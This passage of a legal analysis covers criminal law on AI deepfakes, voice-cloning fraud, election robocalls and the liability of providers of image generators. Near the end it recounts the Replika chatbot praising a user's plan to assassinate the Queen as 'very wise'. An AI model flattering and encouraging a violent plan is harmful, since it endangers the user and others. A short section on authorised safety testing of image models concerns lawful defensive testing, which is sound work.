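| Netherlands | Crime, on the reading of the Amsterdam court | Crime, according to the government and the 2021 ruling in The Hague | Not distinguishable from real at first sight |
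| Canada | Crime since 18 July 2026, up to 10 years | Not covered by the amended offence | Likely to be mistaken for a recording |
| United States (federal) | Crime since 19 May 2025, up to 2 years | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | Indistinguishable from authentic |
| South Korea | Crime, up to 7 years | Crime, up to 7 years; possessing or watching, up to 3 | No express test |
| Italy | Crime if it causes harm, 1 to 5 years | Not covered | Able to deceive |

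### Making an image and keeping it

The table shows wide agreement that sharing a convincing sexual deepfake should be a crime, but much less agreement about making one for oneself. Some Canadian politicians described their bill as a ban on creating deepfakes, but the offence it amended covers only publishing, distributing and similar acts. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make such images accessible to the public, and lets each state decide whether to punish private creation. Taiwan punishes the maker only if he intends to distribute the image.

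Goudsmit Samaritter and her co-authors argue that a sexual deepfake takes away the depicted person's choice not to appear in pornography and violates her sexual integrity, the right to make her own decisions about her sexuality. Both wrongs occur even if nobody else sees the image. Criminal law already accepts that a person can suffer this kind of wrong without knowing. For example, a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom commits a crime even if he shows nobody the film and she never learns of it. Another reason for punishment is the risk that the file will reach other people, as the pictures in *Zidel* and *Mecham* did.

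The opponents reply that the landlord learns something true about the tenant's body that she had kept from him, whereas the maker of a deepfake learns nothing, because the image is only a guess. They argue that he has a fantasy in a realistic form, and that the law does not punish people for having fantasies or sketching them on paper. In 2022 the Law Commission advised against an offence of making such images without sharing them. It doubted that there was enough evidence of harm, and feared that the offence would be hard to enforce and would criminalise too many people, many of them young. Parliament created such an offence in 2025.

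As evidence of harm, Goudsmit Samaritter relies on interviews by Clare McGlynn and colleagues with victims of image-based abuse, who described isolation, constant fear that the pictures would reappear, and a loss of freedom. She notes that few of them were victims of deepfakes, and that the research shows the same kind of harm but not that it is equally severe. The victims also knew about the pictures, so their accounts are little evidence of harm to a woman who never learns that a man has a deepfake of her on his phone.

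Goudsmit Samaritter's best argument for the Amsterdam judgment has the same limit. She says a convincing fake wrongs the person in it because viewers respond as though they had really seen her, but a maker who is the only viewer knows he has not. If private creation deserves punishment, the reason must be that he used her likeness sexually without asking, and realism then matters less than the statutes imply. A detailed drawing from the same holiday picture would use her likeness too. Legislators have nonetheless kept the realism requirement, perhaps because a convincing file can do much more damage if it gets out. On that reasoning, the creation offence is partly one of preparation, much like the British justification for criminalising pseudo-photographs in 1994.

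Freedom of expression also limits prosecution, though mostly for images that nobody would believe. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that showed public figures in sexual positions, with heads taken from newspaper photographs. It held that an Austrian ban on exhibiting the painting violated the artists' association's rights, because the work was satirical and did not claim to depict reality. Goudsmit Samaritter and colleagues doubt that the maker of a realistic deepfake could rely on that decision. In the United States, someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private has a stronger position, because *Stanley* protects possessing even obscene material at home. A state that punished him would also have to explain what harm he had caused, which New Hampshire could not do in *Zidel* even though the faces were children's.

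Privacy can be used to argue both for and against criminalising images that are never shared. Police can seldom discover such an image without searching someone's phone, and they usually find it while looking for something else. If a single prompt is enough to begin an offence, they have a reason to search many more phones, including teenagers' phones. English law moderates this a little by making the creation offence triable only in magistrates' courts and allowing a reasonable excuse. South Korea's offence of viewing these images goes furthest. Unless courts require proof that the viewer knew what he would see, a pupil who opens a link in a class chat may commit the offence before he can decide to close the page.

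## Deception with cloned voices and fabricated recordings

A man who clones a student's voice from videos she has posted, then calls her grandfather and begs in that voice for bail money, commits fraud because he knowingly lies to get money. He would commit the same offence if he hired an actress to imitate her. A court does not have to decide whether the call is a "recording" or an "image" of the student. Fraud is a technology-neutral offence, meaning that a legislature defines it by conduct or harm, whatever tool the offender uses.

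The man who sold audiobooks in a narrator's cloned voice avoided committing fraud only because he labelled them as synthetic. If he had sold them as her own readings, he would have lied to every buyer for money, and the prosecutor would not have needed to argue that a voice can be stolen. But the buyers would be the victims of that fraud, and the narrator would be at most a witness.

### A loan that belonged to nobody else

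English fraud law used to be harder to apply. Until 2007 it consisted of several narrow offences, and in 1996 one of them proved not to cover an ordinary bank transfer. Preddy and two other defendants had made false statements in mortgage applications, and prosecutors charged them under section 15 of the Theft Act 1968 with dishonestly obtaining, by deception, "property belonging to another".

A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The customer's right to that money is a chose in action, meaning a right that can be enforced only by suing. When a lender paid out a loan, its right against its own bank was reduced, and the borrower or his solicitor gained a new right against a different bank. According to the summary in *Regina v Preddy; Regina v Slade; Regina v Dhillon*, the House of Lords held that the transfer extinguished one right and created another. The new right had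 never belonged to the lender, so the borrowers had not obtained another's property.

The Law Gazette reported much alarm among prosecutors and lenders, and noted that the reasoning applied to cheques as well as electronic payments. The problem therefore lay in the offence, which was defined in terms of a thing passing from one owner to the next. The Dutch Supreme Court had avoided it in 1982 by considering what money in an account is for, whereas the Lords considered what legally happens when it moves. The Lords' ruling could help people convicted years earlier. In *Garner, William*, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, found a 1990 conviction materially similar to Preddy's.

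Thirteen days after the ruling, a Home Office minister promised legislation "at the earliest possible opportunity" (Hansard (1996)). The Law Commission reported in October, and by the end of the year Parliament had created an offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception. Like the German law on electricity, the new offence closed one gap, but it also added to the overlapping deception offences in English law.

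### The Fraud Act 2006

The general repair came ten years later. The Fraud Act 2006 replaced the old deception offences with a single offence of fraud, which a person can commit in three ways. The most common is fraud by false representation. The prosecution must prove that the defendant:

- dishonestly made a false representation;
- knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading;
- intended by making it to gain money or other property, or to cause somebody else to lose it or risk losing it.

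The old offence required the prosecution to prove that the lie worked and that property changed hands. Under the 2006 Act, the crime is complete when the defendant makes the representation, even if the grandfather recognises the trick and hangs up. A court does not have to trace what passed between two banks, so the problem in *Preddy* does not arise.

The Act also covers lies told to machines. English courts had generally thought that only a human mind can be deceived, which became a problem when people began dealing with cash machines and websites. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice to a bank's automated voice check therefore commits the same offence as one who uses it on a clerk.

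The words "might be" also help prosecutors in cases involving generative models. A trader who lets a chatbot write his sales messages may not know that a particular claim is false. But if he knows that the software sometimes invents things and sends the messages anyway, he may know that they might be untrue. The prosecution would still have to prove that he was dishonest, so carelessness alone would not be enough.

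But "gain" and "loss" in the Act refer only to money or other property, so someone who lies to win a vote or humiliate an enemy usually commits no fraud.

### Songs that only bots played

The American offence of wire fraud, which prosecutors used against Bertram Seidlitz in the 1970s, is about as adaptable as the offence under the 2006 Act, and neither requires the deception to succeed.

Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, created thousands of accounts on music streaming services and had them play his own tracks continuously. Prosecutors said he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). The Washington Times (2026) reports that he used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of tracks so he could spread the plays across them, because the services would have noticed an enormous number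 of plays for one song.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged him in September 2024 with offences including wire fraud and money laundering (CMU). He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*).

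The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) presents Smith's case as the first criminal case of music streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence". Smith deceived the services by making them believe that people were listening to the AI songs, and the charge would have been the same if he had recorded every track himself. The software only made the fraud harder to detect.

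Prosecutors could charge Smith with fraud because he was after money. Lori Drew's false MySpace profile was also a deception, but she had no financial motive, so prosecutors tried the hacking statute instead.

### A president's voice on the telephone

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". The call appeared to come from a local Democrat's number. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising it and had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

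The state charged him under two laws that do not mention AI, both quoted in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). One makes it a felony to knowingly attempt to deter another person from voting "based on fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". The other makes it a misdemeanour to place a telephone call in which the caller "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Neither requires a financial motive.

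Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate at a single trial in Belknap County. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) describes his defence. He testified that he had meant to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not approved. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. The jury acquitted him on all counts on 13 June 2025.

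Juries give no reasons, so nobody can know which argument worked, and the verdict does not bind any other court. None of the reported arguments depended on the voice being synthetic, and a human impressionist on trial could have made the same points about the straw poll and the undeclared candidate. The recording did complicate the impersonation charge, because Kramer did not speak on the call and so did not literally represent *himself* as anybody. Prosecutors dealt with this by alleging that he was legally accountable for the conduct of others.

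The wording of the message may also have helped him. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday" is close to an opinion of the kind voters often hear from campaigns. Listeners had to infer the false claim that voting on Tuesday would prevent them from voting in November. The clearest falsehood was the speaker's identity, which the suppression offence covers only if "deceptive grounds" can include a false voice.

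Civil law and regulation were more effective, at least on paper. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million under a statute against false caller identification, for disguising the telephone number and not for cloning the voice. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable to three voters on several grounds, including violations of a federal ban on unsolicited calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and a New Hampshire law against misrepresenting the origin of political calls. The state law covers information about a party as well as a candidate, so it mattered much less whether Biden was a candidate.

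The three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the judge still considered them victims of an unlawful attempt to stop them from voting. The judge noted that the acquittal did not bar their claims, because civil cases require less proof. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court took the allegations against him as true. Companies that had helped distribute the calls contested the legal theories, and the court ruled that the Voting Rights Act claim was viable. Those companies settled before trial. Kramer owes the voters $7,500 each. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay (*Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*), and he has also refused to pay the fine.

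### A principal's voice in Maryland

In the same month, a recording spread through the community around Pikesville High School in Maryland. In it, the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to disparage Black students and Jewish people. Angry callers overwhelmed the school, threats led police to patrol Eiswert's home, and the school system temporarily removed him from his post. Investigators concluded that the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI. Eiswert had begun investigating payments Darien had made to his roommate and had told Darien that his contract would not be renewed.

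Scott Shellenberger, the local chief prosecutor, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that his office searched the law books and thought, "Oh my goodness, there's nothing there". The office eventually found the offence of disturbing school activities, which carries at most six months in jail. Under the law, as quoted in *Call to Stop Criminalizing Youth Behavior Through House Bill 615* (2025), a person may not "willfully disturb or otherwise willfully prevent the orderly conduct" of a school's activities. The article objects that the law can apply to pupils who swear or have tantrums.

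Prosecutors also charged Darien with theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to the school offence alone, acknowledging the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail (Newsday). In November 2026 a federal court sentenced him for sexually exploiting a child, a separate crime that police uncovered when they searched his devices (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

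The recording obviously disrupted the school, so the school offence applies on its ordinary wording. But that offence protects the running of the school, not Eiswert himself. Shellenberger said he would have had no clear way to prosecute over the recording if the victim had not been a school principal. A victim in another job would have had to bring a civil suit.

Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor and former Justice Department official, disagreed that the law needed to change. He told The Banner that splicing words together on a tape recorder would have raised the same issues, and that this was "a new form of fraud to commit old crimes". The comparison is right but does not support his conclusion. If a spliced tape would have left Shellenberger with the same single minor offence, the gap in the law is older than AI, and cheap voice cloning makes it matter more.

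### Who has to be deceived

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| | Was money sought? | Who was the target of the lie? | Offence available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Yes, royalties | The streaming services, which also paid | Wire fraud | 18 months in prison |
| Kramer | Not from the people he called | Thousands of voters | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Acquitted; civil judgment and fine |
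| Darien | No | Staff, parents and the public | Disturbing a school | Four months in jail |

Fraud charges work when the person deceived also bears the loss, as in Smith's case. In Darien's case, many people believed the recording, but it hurt Eiswert, who said from the start that it was fake. When the person deceived is not the person harmed, and nobody has handed over money, a prosecutor has to look for an offence tied to the setting, such as an election or a school, and success depends on the details of that setting.

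English law might have covered Darien's conduct in another way. Under the Fraud Act, the person who suffers the loss need not be the person who hears the lie, and loss includes not getting money one would otherwise have received. Someone who fakes a recording to get a head teacher dismissed therefore arguably intends to cause the loss of a salary. A jury would have to be sure that he intended the head teacher to lose the salary and not only his reputation. This argument seems to fit the words of the Act, though it would be a new use of it.

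Maryland's identity fraud law already prohibited assuming another person's identity, but mainly when the purpose was to obtain a benefit, avoid a debt or escape prosecution. After an impersonation bill failed in 2025, the Maryland General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 8* (2026), which has been in force since 1 October. The new law makes it a felony to use AI or a deepfake, with fraudulent intent, to harm somebody by impersonating or falsely depicting a person. "Harm" means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if there are two or more victims.

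The same Act also extends the older offence to people who assume somebody's identity, with fraudulent intent, to harm or harass that person. This version applies regardless of the technology used, but carries only up to one year. Someone who rings a newspaper and imitates the principal's voice unaided therefore risks a fifth of the sentence he would risk by using a voice cloner, though the injury may be the same. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio recordings, but they must be "indistinguishable" from a real person, and the Act defines that word only for images. In a case like Eiswert's, a prosecutor would therefore do better to rely on the words "artificial intelligence".

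### Election deepfakes and free speech

Kramer's acquittal might suggest that states need an offence aimed directly at fake recordings of politicians. Many states have passed laws on such recordings, but the First Amendment has proved a serious obstacle. California's AB 2839 of 2024 restricted "materially deceptive" digital content about elections, meaning media altered to appear authentic, and allowed anyone who received it to sue for damages. Satire was permitted if labelled. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law together with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others.

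California defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm (*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025)). Judge John Mendez struck it down on 29 August 2025. He found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker (Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025)), so it had to pass strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not the least restrictive means, and that it compelled speech as well as censoring it (Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025)). Earlier that month he had struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove the kind of posts AB 2839 restricted. California appealed in September.

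The difficulty goes back to *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on falsely claiming military honours. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that, under the ruling, falsity alone does not remove a statement from the First Amendment's protection. He added that lies do not necessarily get as much protection as true speech, and that some courts might treat deepfakes differently. The justices accepted fraud law because it punishes lies told to obtain something of value. The requirement of money or property, which keeps Darien's conduct from counting as fraud, is therefore part of what makes fraud law constitutional.

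A legislature can substitute another specific harm. Maryland used distress and economic damage. The state attorney general's office had advised that the earlier bill would probably survive if it was limited to harmful false speech and did not cover parody. New Hampshire's suppression offence concerns lies that keep people from voting, which a state can justify banning more easily than lies about candidates. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

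Minnesota has gone further and made some election deepfakes a crime. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* summarises the offence as sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election, knowing it is a deepfake and intending to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result. Kramer's defences about the straw poll and the missing name would probably have been weaker against that wording, although he could still have said he only meant to give a warning. But nearly everyone who publishes political satire before an election hopes to damage a candidate or sway some votes, so the intent requirement does little to distinguish Kramer from Kohls.

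Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked the courts to suspend the Minnesota law while they challenged it. A lower court refused, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The Eighth Circuit found only that the lower court had not abused its discretion, and did not decide whether a state may punish people for such recordings. X, Elon Musk's social network, also challenged the law. A judge rejected its argument that a federal law protecting platforms overrides the Minnesota offence, but did not rule on its First Amendment claim.

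## Criminal liability of those who build or supply the tools

Steven Kramer stood trial alone for the Biden robocalls. The magician who made the recording said he had not known what Kramer would do with it, and prosecutors charged neither him nor the company whose software cloned the voice. Criminal law can punish the supplier of a tool, but usually only if the supplier had the necessary knowledge or intention. A company with millions of customers rarely knows what any one of them is planning. German lawyers have examined how far the ordinary law on aiding a crime applies to such companies, while Britain has made it a crime to build or supply certain tools.

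### What a helper has to know

Aiding and abetting requires that someone else, the principal, commits a crime. The prosecution must prove that the helper assisted or encouraged that crime and knew enough about it. Assistance is easy to prove against the provider of a generative model, because a user who generates an illegal image is the principal and used the provider's software to do it. It makes no difference that the user could have used another model.

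Knowledge is much harder to prove. In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the defendant had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that burglars used six weeks later to break into a London bank. He admitted suspecting something illegal, but said he thought the men wanted to break up stolen goods. The court upheld his conviction, ruling that a helper must know the type of crime the principal has in mind, though not the date or the place. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the helper must also intend to assist. A jury may treat the helper's foresight of the crime as evidence of that intention, but foresight alone is not enough to convict.

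A shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives can be fairly sure that somebody will eventually use one to wound a person, but nobody considers the shopkeeper guilty. The provider of a general-purpose model can make the same argument. That argument is weaker for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because the company can see what its customers ask for and refuse them.

English prosecutors could also use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will assist it. The crime need not happen. A provider who believes that some users will make illegal images, and that its software will help them, comes close to committing this offence. But the Act gives a defence to anyone who proves they acted reasonably, and a court would probably accept it from a provider with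 sensible safeguards. Prosecutors do not appear to have brought this charge against the maker of a model.

### A German study of model providers

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines when a provider is criminally liable under German law for CSAM its users make. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars assessed the same scenarios separately. Two computer scientists compared the answers, and the lawyers settled their differences in discussion. Their conclusions are an expert reading of the statute, and German courts may read it differently.

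In the baseline scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model for anyone to download. He has used state-of-the-art methods to make illegal output less likely, but his terms of use do not mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model and deliberately generates realistic abuse images on his own computer, where the developer can neither see nor stop him. The user is the principal offender. The developer may be liable for assisting him, but only if he acted intentionally, because the German offence does not cover negligence.

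However, German law defines intent broadly enough to include conditional intent, where a person regards a result as possible and accepts it. Someone who sees the same risk but trusts that the result will not occur is only negligent. Most of the factors in the study matter because they help a court decide whether the provider acted with conditional intent or negligently. Companies cannot commit crimes in Germany, so the defendant would be an individual, normally the person legally responsible for the company rather than its engineers.

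#### Safeguards, hosting and modified models

The provider's safeguards matter most. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed if the safeguards reduce the risk of abuse to a level the criminal law tolerates. This should protect the developer in the baseline scenario. If the safeguards are missing or out of date, a court may infer that the provider consciously accepted the risk.

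They also specify that the safeguards on a company-hosted model must be up to date each time a user makes a request, and those on a downloadable model at the moment of download, which may come years after publication. A researcher who leaves an old model in an archive could therefore become liable because the state of the art has improved. That seems doubtful, since a defence lawyer would answer that the researcher's act was to publish the model, that German law requires intention at the time of the act, and that leaving a file where it is can be a crime only for somebody with a legal duty to remove it.

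A provider who hosts a model can update the filters, block a customer or shut the service down, which is why the study recommends hosting over downloads. But he may also learn what his customers are making, and after that he can hardly say he trusted that nothing would happen. If his servers store illegal images, European law protects him until he has actual knowledge of them, and then he must remove them without delay. If he lets users share results and knows they are sharing CSAM, he may be helping them distribute it. If he sells users' histories knowing what they contain, he may himself be the principal in a distribution offence.

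When a third party modifies a model and releases the new version, liability shifts mainly, but not entirely, to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. The way a provider advertises a model can also count against him. Listing nudity among its uses helps to prove intention, and offering it for making CSAM makes his intention clear. Moving the server abroad gives him little protection, because German law allows prosecutors to pursue this offence wherever it happens.

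#### A ban as evidence

Many providers forbid illegal use in their terms. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that a clause forbidding CSAM does not protect the provider, and that prosecutors could even use it as evidence that the provider foresaw and accepted the abuse.

A clause forbidding a use is good evidence that the provider foresaw that use, but poor evidence that it accepted the risk, and if anything it suggests the opposite. If the provider then ignores reports that users are breaking the clause, the evidence against it is its inaction. If the clause alone counted against providers, they would have a reason to leave it out, although this would not help them much, because after several years of news reports few developers of image models could claim that the possibility had never occurred to them. The same problem arises with the risk assessments that the European Union's AI Act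 requires from some providers, since a company that does the assessment properly will have a document showing what it knew.

A provider could also rely on German decisions about ordinary business. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of bank employees who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. An ordinary commercial service counts as aiding if the employee knows that the customer's only aim is a crime. If he merely thinks a crime possible, he is normally not guilty, unless the risk was so high that he in effect sided with a customer who was plainly inclined to commit one. This rule seems to protect the provider of a widely used general-purpose model, but not someone who advertises a model on a forum for offenders.

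It is hard to say whether any of this will lead to prosecutions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider, but they cite an early internet case. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the company's internet service to access CSAM. A higher court overturned the judgment in 1999, and a 2007 statute settled the legal position of such companies.

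### The British offence on image-generators

British prosecutors will not have to prove that a supplier helped a particular user. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that is complete when somebody deals with the tool, even if no user ever makes a picture. It will be a crime in England and Wales:

- to make or adapt a thing for use in creating CSA images, or in facilitating their creation;
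- to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. "CSA images" covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and also prohibited images such as drawings, so the offence extends to a model adapted to draw abusive cartoons. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

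A person who possesses such a generator has a defence if he proves that somebody sent it to him unasked and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who possesses or supplies one also has a defence if he proves that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The person who made it has neither defence. Other defences protect people investigating crime, the security services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that hosts other people's files commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a generator and removes it promptly on finding out.

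The section applies to companies, unlike German law. If a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, that officer is guilty too. Both words imply that the officer knew what was going on, so a director who paid no attention would probably not be liable. British companies and nationals can also commit the offence abroad.

#### Does it reach a general-purpose model?

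Almost any capable image model could produce an illegal picture if its safeguards failed, so liability depends heavily on the words "made or adapted for use". The same phrase appears in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", or one that the person carrying it intends for such use. A flick knife is made for causing injury, and a bottle that somebody has broken for a fight is adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, so the prosecution has to prove that the person carrying it intended to injure someone with it.

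In 2026 Parliament reused the words "made or adapted for use" but left out the alternative based on the possessor's intent. On the 1953 approach, a general-purpose model, like a kitchen knife, falls outside those words, even if its possessor plans to generate abuse images with it. He would not possess a CSA image-generator, though he would commit the older offence of making an indecent image if he succeeded.

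The government takes the same view in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, for example by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to adapted models featuring 128 named victims of abuse. However, a court would look first at the Act, which does not contain the word "optimise". The section also forbids making a generator, but the factsheet lists only adapting, possessing and supplying one.

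Some cases will still be difficult. A father might train a model on photographs of his daughter to make birthday cards. The file may be no different from one that an offender would make of the same girl, so the prosecution would have to prove the purpose of the person who adapted it. That may be difficult if that person is unknown and the defendant merely downloaded the file. A developer might also adapt a general model to produce pornography with adults, knowing that it will now draw children more readily as well. Under the German study's approach, the model's purpose would be some evidence that he accepted this result. Under section 72, he has arguably not adapted the model for CSA images.

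English courts also presume that Parliament does not create serious offences without a mental element, which supports the narrow reading. They are therefore unlikely to convict a developer merely because his model turned out to be good at something he never wanted it to do.

Section 72 was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. Under the Act's commencement section, ministers will set its start date by regulations.

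### Nudification tools

The parallel offence for images of adults, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The offence is broader in one important respect, because the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the thing was being made, adapted, supplied or offered for that use. The maximum sentence is three years' imprisonment.

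A developer cannot escape liability by saying that he only meant to sell an app for trying on swimwear, because the court can look at the app's name, its advertisements, its sample pictures and what customers mostly did with it. Possession is not an offence, although Osborne Clarke's law firm summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), suggests that it is by describing the two new offences together.

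The reasonable-person test could also reach a general-purpose chatbot. A reasonable person would not normally think that a company supplies a general image model "for use as" a nudification tool, just as they would not think this of a photo editor. That might change if newspapers had reported for weeks that people were using the chatbot to digitally undress women, and the company kept offering the feature. A prosecutor would argue that undressing women had become one of the uses for which the company supplied the chatbot. The company would reply that one abuse among many ordinary uses does not change what a product is for. No court appears to have decided the point, and the wording supports either reading.

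The defence suits such a company better than anything in section 72. A defendant is not guilty if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to create intimate images of someone without their consent. This resembles the German study's emphasis on state-of-the-art safeguards, except that in England the burden of proof is on the defendant. A company that hosts its model can point to its filters, its monitoring and the accounts it has closed, whereas the developer of a downloadable model has to rely on what he did before releasing it.

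The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police forces guidance on the offence. The department published it on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot settle what "for use as" means.

The table compares the three forms of liability.

| | Aiding, in German law | CSA image-generators, section 72 | Nudification tools, section 99 |
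|---|---|---|---|
| Must a user commit a crime? | Yes | No | No |
| State of mind | Foresaw the user's crime and accepted it | Probably a purpose of creating CSA images, for the maker | A reasonable person's view of what the tool is for |
| Effect of good safeguards | Aiding unlikely | No express defence | Defence of all reasonable steps |
| Possession alone | Not covered | Crime | Not covered |
| Applies to companies | No, only individuals | Yes, and to officers who consent or connive | Yes, and to officers who consent or connive |
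| Maximum prison term | Depends on the user's offence, reduced for a helper | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Yes | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

### Manuals and services

A person can also help offenders by explaining how to make such images. Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, which newspapers call a paedophile manual. Parliament defined such abuse partly by reference to the offence of making indecent photographs, but excluded pseudo-photographs. In spring 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found offenders sharing guides to making CSAM with AI. The 2015 offence did not cover these guides, although anybody who followed them would have committed a crime.

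Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap by amending a definition so that the offence will extend to advice about "creating CSA images", including pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. An "item" is anything that records information, so a chatbot's answer that a user saves to a file could qualify. As of August, this amendment also had no starting date.

Section 77 is aimed at people who run websites for offenders. It makes it a crime to provide, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, and the maximum sentence is ten years. In theory it could apply to the operator of an image generator, but the prosecution would have to prove that intention. According to the government's factsheet, a provider is not criminally responsible if offenders use the service without the provider's knowledge or intention.

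### How a tester can lawfully try to make an illegal image

Safety testers already risk prosecution for making any illegal image they get a model to produce. Once section 72 is in force, a laboratory that examines a seized CSA image-generator for a software company will also possess it illegally, unless one of the defences applies, such as the one for investigating crime.

Under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can make regulations that give a defence to testers they have authorised. Those testers may investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used that way even if it was not. The power covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable with a fine, and charge fees.

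In the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers justified the power by saying that companies should be able to check safeguards from the start. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise the tester. Both Houses must approve the regulations, according to a government paper published by the UK Parliament.

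The defence can apply to the offence on CSA image-generators but not to the one on nudification tools. This will seldom matter to somebody who only tries out a tool, because possessing a nudification tool is not a crime. It might matter to a researcher who adapts a model to see how easily its safeguards fail and then passes the result to a colleague. She would have to argue that no reasonable person would think she had made it for use as a generator. Ministers can extend the defence to other offences by further regulations.

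### An output that nobody intended

Complicity and the new offences all require a person who wanted, accepted or at least should have noticed a forbidden use. A chatbot can contribute to a crime even when there is no such person.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a companion he had created on Replika, a chatbot app. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making a threat to kill, and possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric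 hospital.

A friend who sent Chail those messages and meant them could have been prosecuted for encouraging the crime. The chatbot could not be prosecuted, because a program is not a legal person. The company behind Replika is one, but to convict it of encouraging Chail, a prosecutor would have had to show that somebody there knew of his plan and meant to support it. The software produced its replies in a private conversation, and nobody at the company chose them.

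The chatbot may also have influenced Chail less than it first appears. He wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops at Amritsar in 1919, and before he began using Replika he had applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family. He was also psychotic by the time of the attack. The chatbot agreed with him, but he might well have gone to Windsor without it. Encouragement can be a crime even when it makes no difference, so this doubt would not have been a defence for a human friend who encouraged him. But it does weaken the case as evidence that the law needs a new offence.

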